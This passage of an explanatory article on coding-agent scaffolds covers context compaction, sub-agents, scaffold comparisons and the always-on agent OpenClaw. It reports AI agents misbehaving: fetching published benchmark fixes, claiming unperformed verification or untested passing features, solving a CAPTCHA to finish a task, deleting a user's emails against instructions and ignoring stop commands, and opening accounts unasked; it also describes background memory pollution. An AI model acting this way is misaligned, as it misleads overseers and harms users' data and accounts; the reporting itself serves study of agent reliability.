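But Agentless can't recover from an early mistake. If the first call leaves out *filters.py*, all 20 repairs will be in the wrong place, and no later stage can search again. A ReAct agent that edited the wrong file would see the test fail and could look elsewhere. Voting filters out occasional mistakes, but if the model misreads the bug report the same way most of the time, the wrong repair wins.

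When Agentless runs with Anthropic's models, it offers an editing tool that always returns "File is successfully edited", although no file has changed. Agentless uses the tool calls only to collect edits in a structured format, and it applies them later. The false message is harmless because the model takes no further steps that depend on the edit.

### Seven ways to deal with a full context window

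Agentless avoids long histories by design, but an agent that runs for hours needs some way to shorten them. Rombaut counts seven approaches, including doing nothing:

| Approach | Used by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | mini-SWE-agent | The run ends at the limit |
| Fixed rules | SWE-agent, DARS-Agent | Code keeps the first and latest results and drops those in between |
| Separate histories | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover | Each phase has its own messages or a limit on rounds |
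| Selection | Moatless Tools | Code includes the most recent material that fits |
| Automatic summary | Aider, OpenHands, Codex CLI, OpenCode | A model summarises the history at a set length |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | The model then checks whether the summary lost anything important |
| Summary on request | Cline | The model can call a tool to compact its own history |

No approach has become standard, probably because each loses different information. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they can drop an old result that the agent later needs. A summary can keep that result only if the model identifies it as important before it is needed.

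Claude Code also summarises automatically. Anthropic says its summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Suppose a user begins by telling the agent never to rename the shop's public functions. A later summary may include only the request to fix prices, and the agent may then rename a function that other programs depend on. A rule in CLAUDE.md is safer, because the scaffold loads that file from disk in every session. The user can also specify what a summary should preserve.

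If one file is so large that it refills the context immediately after each summary, compaction could repeat indefinitely. Claude Code stops compacting after a few such attempts and shows an error.

A scaffold can shorten the record of a run or only the model's view of it, and the difference matters to anyone investigating the run afterwards. Aider replaces old messages with a summary. OpenHands adds a marker to a permanent log of events and uses the marker to build a shorter context. With that log, a person can replay the full run, including events that were no longer in the model's context when it made a mistake.

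### Sub-agents

A sub-agent keeps material out of the main history in the first place. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that every file and abandoned idea otherwise stays in the context window, which slows the agent down and raises its cost. If a sub-agent reads 30 files of 2,000 tokens each to find where the shop calculates tax, and returns a 500-token answer, the main context grows by 500 tokens instead of 60,000. The sub-agent's own model calls still cost money.

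Claude Code includes a sub-agent for this purpose, Explore, which can search and read but has no file-editing tools. Users can define other sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Five of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study also let an agent start sub-agents explicitly. Codex CLI limits how deeply sub-agents can nest, which prevents endless delegation.

The main agent doesn't see the sub-agent's steps. If Explore missed a second tax calculation in another folder, its answer may look complete, and nothing in the main context would show the omission. Sub-agents can also lack instructions that the main agent has. According to Anthropic, Explore starts without the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money, so it wouldn't see a note there saying that the tax code has moved. An ordinary sub-agent also can't ask the user questions, so it has to guess or return the question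 with its result.

### Work that continues across sessions

Compaction extends a single session, but a new Claude Code session starts with no conversation history unless the user resumes an old one. What people have written in CLAUDE.md carries over to new sessions. The model can also save its own notes, such as the user's preferences, in MEMORY.md, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. Codex CLI instead uses a background process in which one model extracts lessons from recent sessions and another merges them.

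General notes like these don't record how much of an unfinished job is done. In November 2025, Anthropic described a scaffold for building a whole web application over many sessions, and reported two common failures without it. The agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left a half-finished feature with no explanation. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application worked and declare the job complete.

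To fix this, Anthropic had the first session prepare files for the later ones. It wrote a list of features, more than 200 for a copy of the Claude chat website, and marked every one as failing. It also started a progress file and a git repository to record changes to the code. Each later session read the progress file and the recent changes, checked that the application still ran, worked on one feature, saved its changes and updated the progress file. The instructions allowed these sessions to change a feature's status but not to remove the feature from the list.

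The feature list has the same purpose as BabyAGI's task list, but later sessions aren't meant to lengthen it. The list also defines what "finished" means, which makes it harder for a session to stop early. Its weak point is the status field, because agents marked features as passing without testing them properly. Anthropic improved this by giving the agent a browser so it could click through the application as a user would.

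Running one agent at a time is slow, but adding more creates coordination problems. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it had first let many equal agents claim tasks from a shared file. A lock prevented two agents from taking the same task, but agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

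Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed a task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. With this arrangement, agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The scaffold could therefore keep many agents busy, but the number of lines is weak evidence of how good the browser was.

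Claude Code has a related feature called agent teams, in which a lead session coordinates several others through messages and a shared task list. Anthropic calls it experimental and leaves it off by default. A user can talk to any member of the team directly, whereas a sub-agent reports only to the session that started it.

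## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

mini-SWE-agent gives a model one tool and Claude Code gives it dozens, but a benchmark score alone can't show whether that matters, because the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together. If one company reports 78% for its model in its own scaffold and a rival reports 74% for a different model in a different scaffold, either part could have caused the gap. To measure the scaffold's share, researchers have to keep the model and the tasks fixed and change only the scaffold, as Starace did on GAIA.

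Keeping the model fixed isn't enough to isolate the scaffold's effect, because the same agent gets a different score each time it runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose its most probable next token. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and every later step then built on a different history. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the same problem in agents that operate business software. One Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

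The expected size of this variation follows from the flip rate f, the share of tasks whose result changes between two runs of the same agent. With N tasks whose results don't depend on one another, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(f / N)

If 13% of task results flip between runs, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points on 45 tasks and 1.7 on 445. A ten-point gap between two scaffolds on the 45-task set could therefore be due to chance.

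### Seven models in three coding scaffolds

Liu and Han used reruns as their yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed. Their hard set consists of the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, about 445 of which produced a usable score. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each agent solved, with reruns after the comma:

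| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each scaffold came first with two of the models, and two scaffolds tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scaffolds' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

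Changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of the results, the same as a rerun, while changing the model flipped 26%. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun. Liu and Han checked whether any scaffold reliably succeeded on particular tasks where another failed. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one scaffold in a pair succeeded and the other failed on the same task in both runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five of those cases, and the successful scaffold changed between runs in the other seven.

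Two scaffolds can differ in score even when switching between them appears to flip no more results than a rerun does. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one scaffold and q in the other. The flip rate from switching scaffolds then exceeds the rerun flip rate, averaged over the two scaffolds, by the mean of (p − q)² across tasks. If one scaffold always solved a fifth of the tasks and the other never solved them, those tasks would add 20 percentage points to the flip rate. An advantage of 14 points on every task would add only about 2. Equal flip rates are therefore good evidence that neither scaffold reliably solves a large set of tasks that the other can't, but weak evidence against a moderate advantage on every task.

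Scores on the larger set are a better test of that:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Estimates for individual models are less precise, but they rule out a gap of more than 5 points between the two scaffolds.

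The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why reruns matter even with hundreds of tasks. In the first run, its three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as an effect of the scaffold.

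The same model ran twice in every scaffold on two other kinds of task. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data analysis tasks, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second.

### Where OpenCode lost and where it led

OpenCode's results with Qwen3.8-27B are an exception. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, too much to attribute to chance. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a reply reached the limit, and 33 of them failed.

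Those 33 failures amount to 7.4 points, so cut-off replies could explain most of the gap only if the model would otherwise have solved nearly all of those tasks. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks where at least one OpenCode attempt had hit it. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which supports the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points and led in both runs. On the larger set, the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. A team that tested OpenCode on one model or set of tasks could easily reach the wrong conclusion about another.

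mini-SWE-agent had its own way of failing. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 hard attempts ended because the history no longer fitted in the context window, while the two scaffolds with compaction lost at most one attempt each to this problem. But most of those 11 were tasks that the other scaffolds failed too, so compaction would have saved few of them.

### Agents that fetched the published fix

Liu and Han had to discard an earlier round of results because some agents had looked up the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so the real fix for each bug is on the web. With web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

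When the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix, they succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 71% when they never used the network. The agents chose when to look, so this gap doesn't measure exactly how much the lookup helped. But such lookups could easily distort a comparison of scaffolds, because a scaffold with a better web tool would seem better at programming. Liu and Han stopped relying on the prompt to keep agents offline and blocked access at the network instead.

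### Sixty-six combinations

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. This gave 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, with 6,204 scored trajectories. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each agent solved:

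| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Vendor's own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Claude solved five more tasks than GPT in OpenHands but 19 fewer in PI, a lean scaffold with four tools. The ranking from a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would therefore be wrong for the other.

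The best scaffold also changed with the benchmark for four of the five models. The fifth, Kimi, scored highest in openJiuwen on every benchmark. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT.

openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished coding agent, so Li and colleagues assembled the agent themselves. On two benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4, they added a component that reported the remaining time before each model call. Its results therefore partly reflect their own design choices.

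### What went wrong in the trajectories

To find causes, Li and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task in different scaffolds. In ten pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, models started 180 of 192 responses to errors without a prompt from the scaffold. It mattered more whether the scaffold returned the error in a form the model could use.

PI sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs across two benchmarks, the agent's last command never finished, so the model never received an error. One task required Kimi to use GIMP to move text in an image. Kimi left out the instruction to quit, so GIMP waited for input indefinitely. In PI, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds. Kimi worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and finished the task. GPT depended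 less on a default limit, because it set its own on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI.

OpenHands has the opposite problem. To prevent endless loops, it ends a run after the model repeats the same failing action several times. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A clearer error message or a final warning might have saved some of the OpenHands runs.

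The scaffolds also handled unfinished replies differently. PI ended the run when a reply reached the length limit, much as OpenCode did with Qwen. openJiuwen prompted the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero.

Many failures came at the end, when the agent checked its own work. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen. It wrote a final report for 35 of these, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi had to build its own test because the scaffold didn't provide the official one. It fixed several faults, then compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output and found no differences. openJiuwen prompted Kimi to check everything again, but it repeated the faulty comparison. The official test found 123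 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi removed the remaining fault and passed.

A scaffold can also raise a score by getting the model to do something its user may not want. During one web task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of them then ended the run with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message telling the model to continue working. The model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task, and only this run received full marks.

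These cases explain Kimi's results much better than Claude's. Li and colleagues don't break down the 17 tasks that separate Claude in OpenHands from Claude in PI. Some may involve blocked commands, but the 34 blocked runs are spread over two benchmarks, so we can't attribute them to Claude without more detail.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Liu and Han found that changing the scaffold altered about as many results as a rerun, while Li and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could nearly halve a model's score. They agree that the best scaffold depends on the model but disagree about how large the scaffold's effect is.

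Li and colleagues did no reruns and counted only the last run for each task, so chance could account for some of their gaps, but probably not for Claude's. In the worst case, where each of the 63 tasks is a coin toss, half the results would flip between runs, and the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Claude's 27-point drop is three times that. GPT's 11-point rise is less certain, at 1.25 standard deviations in the worst case and about 2.4 at Liu and Han's flip rate of 13%.

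The tasks explain part of the difference. On the other two benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study, Claude's scores in OpenHands and PI differed by only 7 and 3 points. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, and longer runs give an agent more chances to hang or stop early. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 already solved about 95% of the larger set, which left little room for one scaffold to improve on another.

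The choice of scaffolds matters as well. Liu and Han compared three scaffolds across all seven models, and Li and colleagues used only one of those three, Claude Code. The other two have defaults that hurt some models unusually badly: PI has no time limit, and OpenHands has a problematic rule for ending runs. Liu and Han also gave the scaffolds the same step limit and, for some models, made two of them compact their history at the same point. They installed a search program that OpenCode would otherwise have failed to download offline. Li and colleagues mostly kept each scaffold's own settings, which is closer to what users get but makes the cause of any gap harder to identify.

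Some large effects persist across reruns. Bjarnason and colleagues' results include one that they didn't set out to study. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a richer one called R2E-Gym, over ten runs in each. These averages are too stable for chance to explain the 29-point gap. The two main studies are therefore compatible. Many good scaffolds perform about equally on familiar repair tasks, but a poor match between a model and a scaffold can greatly lower the model's score.

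Public leaderboards also show large gaps between scaffolds, but they are weaker evidence. Guo and colleagues studied 20 models listed on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with at least three scaffolds each. The typical gap between a model's best and worst entries was 13.6 points. Each entry includes five attempts per task, which reduces the effect of chance. But submitters chose their own prompts, versions and budgets, so the gap may not be due to the scaffold alone. Comparing the best and worst of several entries also usually gives a larger gap than comparing two scaffolds picked at random.

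### Tokens and money

Some scaffolds cost far more than others without doing better. In Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that chance could easily produce. For Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds differed in cost by only 8%.

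Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every model call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But total token use also depends on the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

A scaffold that costs more to run can score lower. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and solved 60.3% of the tasks. In DeepSeek Harness, GPT-6 Astra made more than four times as many model calls, cost $19.94 per task and solved 52.4%.

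Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger gap. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

The figure of 40 is probably too high. The reported totals work out to only about 500 to 750 tokens per turn for Goose, depending on the model, compared with roughly 25,000 to 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's count is implausibly low for a scaffold that has to send the model its instructions, tool definitions and history each turn, so it may include only part of the input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

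*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, supports this suspicion. It tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 300 tasks from office work, software engineering and similar fields. OpenCode used an average of 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a ratio of 1.3, though Goose cost slightly more money. The tasks and software versions were different, but that is unlikely to turn a ratio of 40 into 1.3.

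Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report up to 100-fold cost differences at equal accuracy, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Most of their comparisons set a scaffold built for one benchmark against a single general-purpose scaffold. These comparisons show how much specialisation can save on a known kind of task. The researchers warn that the specialised scaffolds may not work as well elsewhere.

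### Changing one part at a time

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small purpose-built scaffold and changes its planning, tools and handling of history separately, because comparisons of whole products can't show which part of a scaffold helped. It tests four models on two coding benchmarks, for a total of 176 settings.

Shortening the history helped most when the context window was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending when the window filled up. The most efficient method first removed old tool results and wrote a summary only if the history was still too long. Fan and colleagues also gave models a tool to retrieve the removed results, but the models rarely used it and it didn't improve accuracy.

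A written plan helped weaker models keep working long enough to try editing the code. Stronger models were about as accurate without a plan, but having one saved money because they repeated fewer checks after an edit. Ready-made file tools mainly helped models that were poor at using the command line.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Their agents had to write whole programs that reproduced the behaviour of existing ones. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

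| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of long histories | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All the parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

General-purpose sub-agents, with roles such as architecture design or test writing, also lowered the scores. The sub-agents that helped had narrower jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's.

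Compression hurt here even though Fan and colleagues found it useful. It reduced the tokens sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but the agents also took far fewer steps and may have lost requirements they needed later. Shortening the history clearly helps when a run would otherwise end, but when there is still room, it can discard useful information without any benefit. Compression can also happen too early. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of the scaffold Nanobot with one DeepSeek model. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a compaction notice before the model had read it.

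Full products did better still on Hu and colleagues' task. Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.45 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.62 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Han found an average gap of 0.2 points between the same two scaffolds on repairs to existing code, so their result may not hold for building a program from scratch. Hu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues showed that runs still vary at that setting, so the smaller gains from individual scaffold parts are less certain.

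### Vendors' products against METR's own scaffolds

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, usually tests models in two scaffolds of its own. Critics have asked whether the vendors' more polished products would give higher scores. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by measuring time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes in about half of its attempts.

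METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which several model calls propose each action and others choose among the proposals. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

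The trajectories suggest why products designed for people may not do better when they run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of starting again.

METR tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, so the result may understate how well OpenAI's own pairing of model and scaffold could perform. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR's earlier measurements suggested that Opus did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

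### What the right match is worth

Across these experiments, changing the scaffold most reliably affects how an agent handles errors, how much it costs to run and how well the scaffold suits the model. The fit between scaffold and model is the hardest of these to predict, because it can depend on a single setting. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher in OpenCode than in any other scaffold, although OpenCode had been its worst scaffold for repairs in Liu and Han's study. Yao and colleagues set the limit on reply length to the maximum each model supports, whereas Liu and Han's OpenCode runs had a limit of 32,000 tokens. The reversal is what one would expect if cut-off replies had caused the earlier losses, although the different tasks may also have contributed.

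Qwen scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose had no tool for reading text files. Other models used the shell instead, but Qwen repeatedly requested the missing tool. Those requests appeared in only 33 of the 261 trajectories that Yao and colleagues inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other cases, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its plan to a file.

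Training can create a similar dependence. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on trajectories from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A company that trains its model inside its own product may benefit from this, but neither METR's results nor Li and colleagues' show a consistent advantage for vendors' own scaffolds.

A poor match between model and scaffold lowers performance substantially, but a team that already has a good general scaffold gains much less from searching for the best one for each model. Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds using one part of their tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Choosing a scaffold for each model, rather than using one for all of them, raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The average score, which includes partly completed tasks, changed by no more than 0.14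 points.

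## OpenClaw: an agent that keeps running between requests

The agents in these experiments each received a task, worked on it and stopped. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, runs all day on a user's own computer or server. It can use the user's email, calendar and other accounts, and it can start work without a message from anyone.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. He dropped an early name, Clawdbot, in January 2026 after trademark complaints from Anthropic, called the project Moltbot for three days, and then renamed it OpenClaw. Interest surged the same week, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub. By then, Steinberger had also announced a move to OpenAI and plans for a non-profit foundation to look after OpenClaw.

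The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), the update changed installation, memory, skills, scheduled jobs and security. Version 2.0 is easier to install, but it leaves the sandbox off by default and does not encrypt passwords stored on disk. Early in the year, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use in state agencies and banks.

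### Chat messages, memory files and skills

A program called the Gateway connects the agent to chat services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord. When the user sends a message, OpenClaw passes it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, runs the model's tool calls and sends back the reply. Users can also install skills, which are folders of instructions like those Anthropic introduced, including skills written by strangers.

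The agent's memory consists of text files that the user can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes four kinds:

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| USER.md | The user's preferences, written as instructions | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts and decisions | At the start of a session |
| Daily notes | Observations and summaries from one day | The last two days' notes when the user starts a new session, older ones through search |
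| DREAMS.md | A diary of changes to long-term memory | Not automatically; it is for people to review |

A scheduled process called dreaming selects material from the daily notes and merges it into MEMORY.md. It favours notes that the agent has retrieved often and for different questions. If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy it gives the model, so the model's context can lack a rule that is in the file.

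### One scheduled wake-up

OpenClaw's developers call a scheduled wake-up a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default prompt in January 2026 included instructions to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, "Consider outstanding tasks" and sometimes check on the user during the day. The model could therefore look through old conversations for something to do.

The developers later narrowed this. The default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, so that a new installation stays quiet. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the newest design, in which a heartbeat is an ordinary scheduled job. Setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. The user can attach a checklist to it, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md.

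Suppose the checklist reads "See whether laptop B is back in stock under $900. Tell me only if it is." One wake-up then goes roughly like this:

```
every 30 minutes:
    if outside the permitted hours or the checklist is empty: skip
    wait until the conversation is idle
    context = instructions + memory + conversation + prompt + checklist
    repeat:
        reply   = model(context, tools)
        context = context + reply + results of any tool calls
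    until reply contains no tool calls
    if reply is "NO_REPLY": send nothing
    else: send reply to the user
```

The first two steps don't use the model. If the user is talking with the agent, the job waits. Then the model receives the checklist and requests the shop's page. If laptop B is available for $879, the model writes a message, and OpenClaw sends it to the user's private chat. If the laptop is still sold out, the model returns the fixed reply and the user sees nothing. The model can also record a result without sending a message, for example that the laptop is back in stock but costs $949.

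An idle agent still costs money, because a job that runs every 30 minutes makes at least 48 model calls a day. If the main conversation contains 50,000 tokens, those calls process 2.4 million tokens of history even when there is nothing to report. The user can make this much cheaper by having each run start in a fresh session, but the model then doesn't receive the earlier conversation.

### How it differs from BabyAGI

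BabyAGI and OpenClaw both act on a standing objective without a request for each step. But BabyAGI adds tasks after every result and has no way to determine that nothing needs doing. An OpenClaw run can end after one reply, and the scheduler, which is ordinary code, starts the next run. In Wang, Zhao and Ding's scheme, the stopping procedure T ends each run, but much of the final state, including the files, carries over into the next run's starting state.

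OpenClaw can also propose recurring tasks. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, if a user makes similar requests several times, the agent offers to schedule the task. It states the task and the time in plain words, creates the job only after the user confirms, and runs it once as a test. If the test fails, the agent removes the job.

This is much closer supervision than BabyAGI's task list had, although part of it depends on the model following its instructions. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes another limit, which code enforces. A job that the agent creates can use only the tools available at the time, and the agent can't add more later.

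The larger difference is that OpenClaw's mistakes can do more harm. The first BabyAGI could only write text, so a pointless task wasted money. OpenClaw runs on models trained to call tools, and its tools may give it access to the user's inbox.

### An inbox emptied without permission

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported the best-known accident in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on her low-stakes test inbox. She then connected her larger main inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete. Although she added "don't action until I tell you to," the agent began deleting emails.

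Yue told the agent to stop several times from her phone, but it did not. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and end the process there. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, so the number is less certain than the order of events.

According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction during compaction. The shortened history evidently kept enough for it to keep working through the inbox, but not the instruction to wait. This would also explain why the agent had behaved well for weeks. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so the test probably didn't trigger compaction.

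OpenClaw already had a feature meant to reduce such losses. Its *Memory* (2026), from 12 January, describes an automatic save before compaction, in which the model writes important information to a file. This helps only if the model recognises the instruction as important and the saved note is in its context when it next acts. Even then, the model could still fail to follow it. A rule in code that blocked deletion without approval would have worked whether or not the model remembered Yue's message.

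In a second case from the same month, an OpenClaw agent created a profile for its user on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches, though he had not explicitly asked for this. The user, a computer science student named Jack Luo, had set up the agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He discovered the profile later and said it didn't represent him authentically. No loss of context was reported.

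Joining a dating site for agents arguably fits an instruction to explore such platforms, so better memory would not have prevented it. Luo's instruction set no limit on which accounts the agent could open in Luo's name, which left that decision to the model. Yue had stated a limit, but it was lost. In both cases the user found out only after the agent had acted.

### Errors that outlast a run

An AutoGPT agent that invented a laptop price could spoil one report. If OpenClaw saves the price in MEMORY.md, the model may receive it in every session until somebody removes it. Let a be the chance that a day's runs write a harmful error into a clean memory, and b the chance that somebody finds and removes an existing error on a given day. In the long run, the share of days on which the memory contains an error is

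a / (a + b)

If a is 1% and b is 5%, the share is about 17%. Without persistent memory, the same mistakes would affect only 1% of days. At 48 runs a day, one bad write in about 4,800 runs is enough to make a equal 1%. The share depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling the chance of removal helps as much as halving the number of new errors.

Removal is hard partly because a scheduled run can go wrong and still report success. yeelongma (2026) tested this in a Chinese-language tutorial, *D24 讓排程自己報告失敗*, with a job that copied facts from a file into a store of linked entries. The agent had instructions to stay silent if the file contained nothing new. All the facts were already in the store, but the agent reported creating four entries and two links, and it had in fact stored duplicate links.

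The scheduler counted this as a success. It records a failure if the run produces an error or if the agent's reply begins with a set failure phrase, but it cannot check whether an ordinary reply is true. This was a single run, but it shows how a daily job could add the same duplicates every day with no failures in its history.

Other people's text can also get into the agent's memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines the version of OpenClaw from 24 January, in which heartbeats ran by default in the same session as the user's conversation. Anything the agent read during a heartbeat, such as a social media post, therefore stayed in the context when the user next asked a question. The agent could later save it to long-term memory. The user didn't have to click on anything and might never know that the agent had read the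 post.

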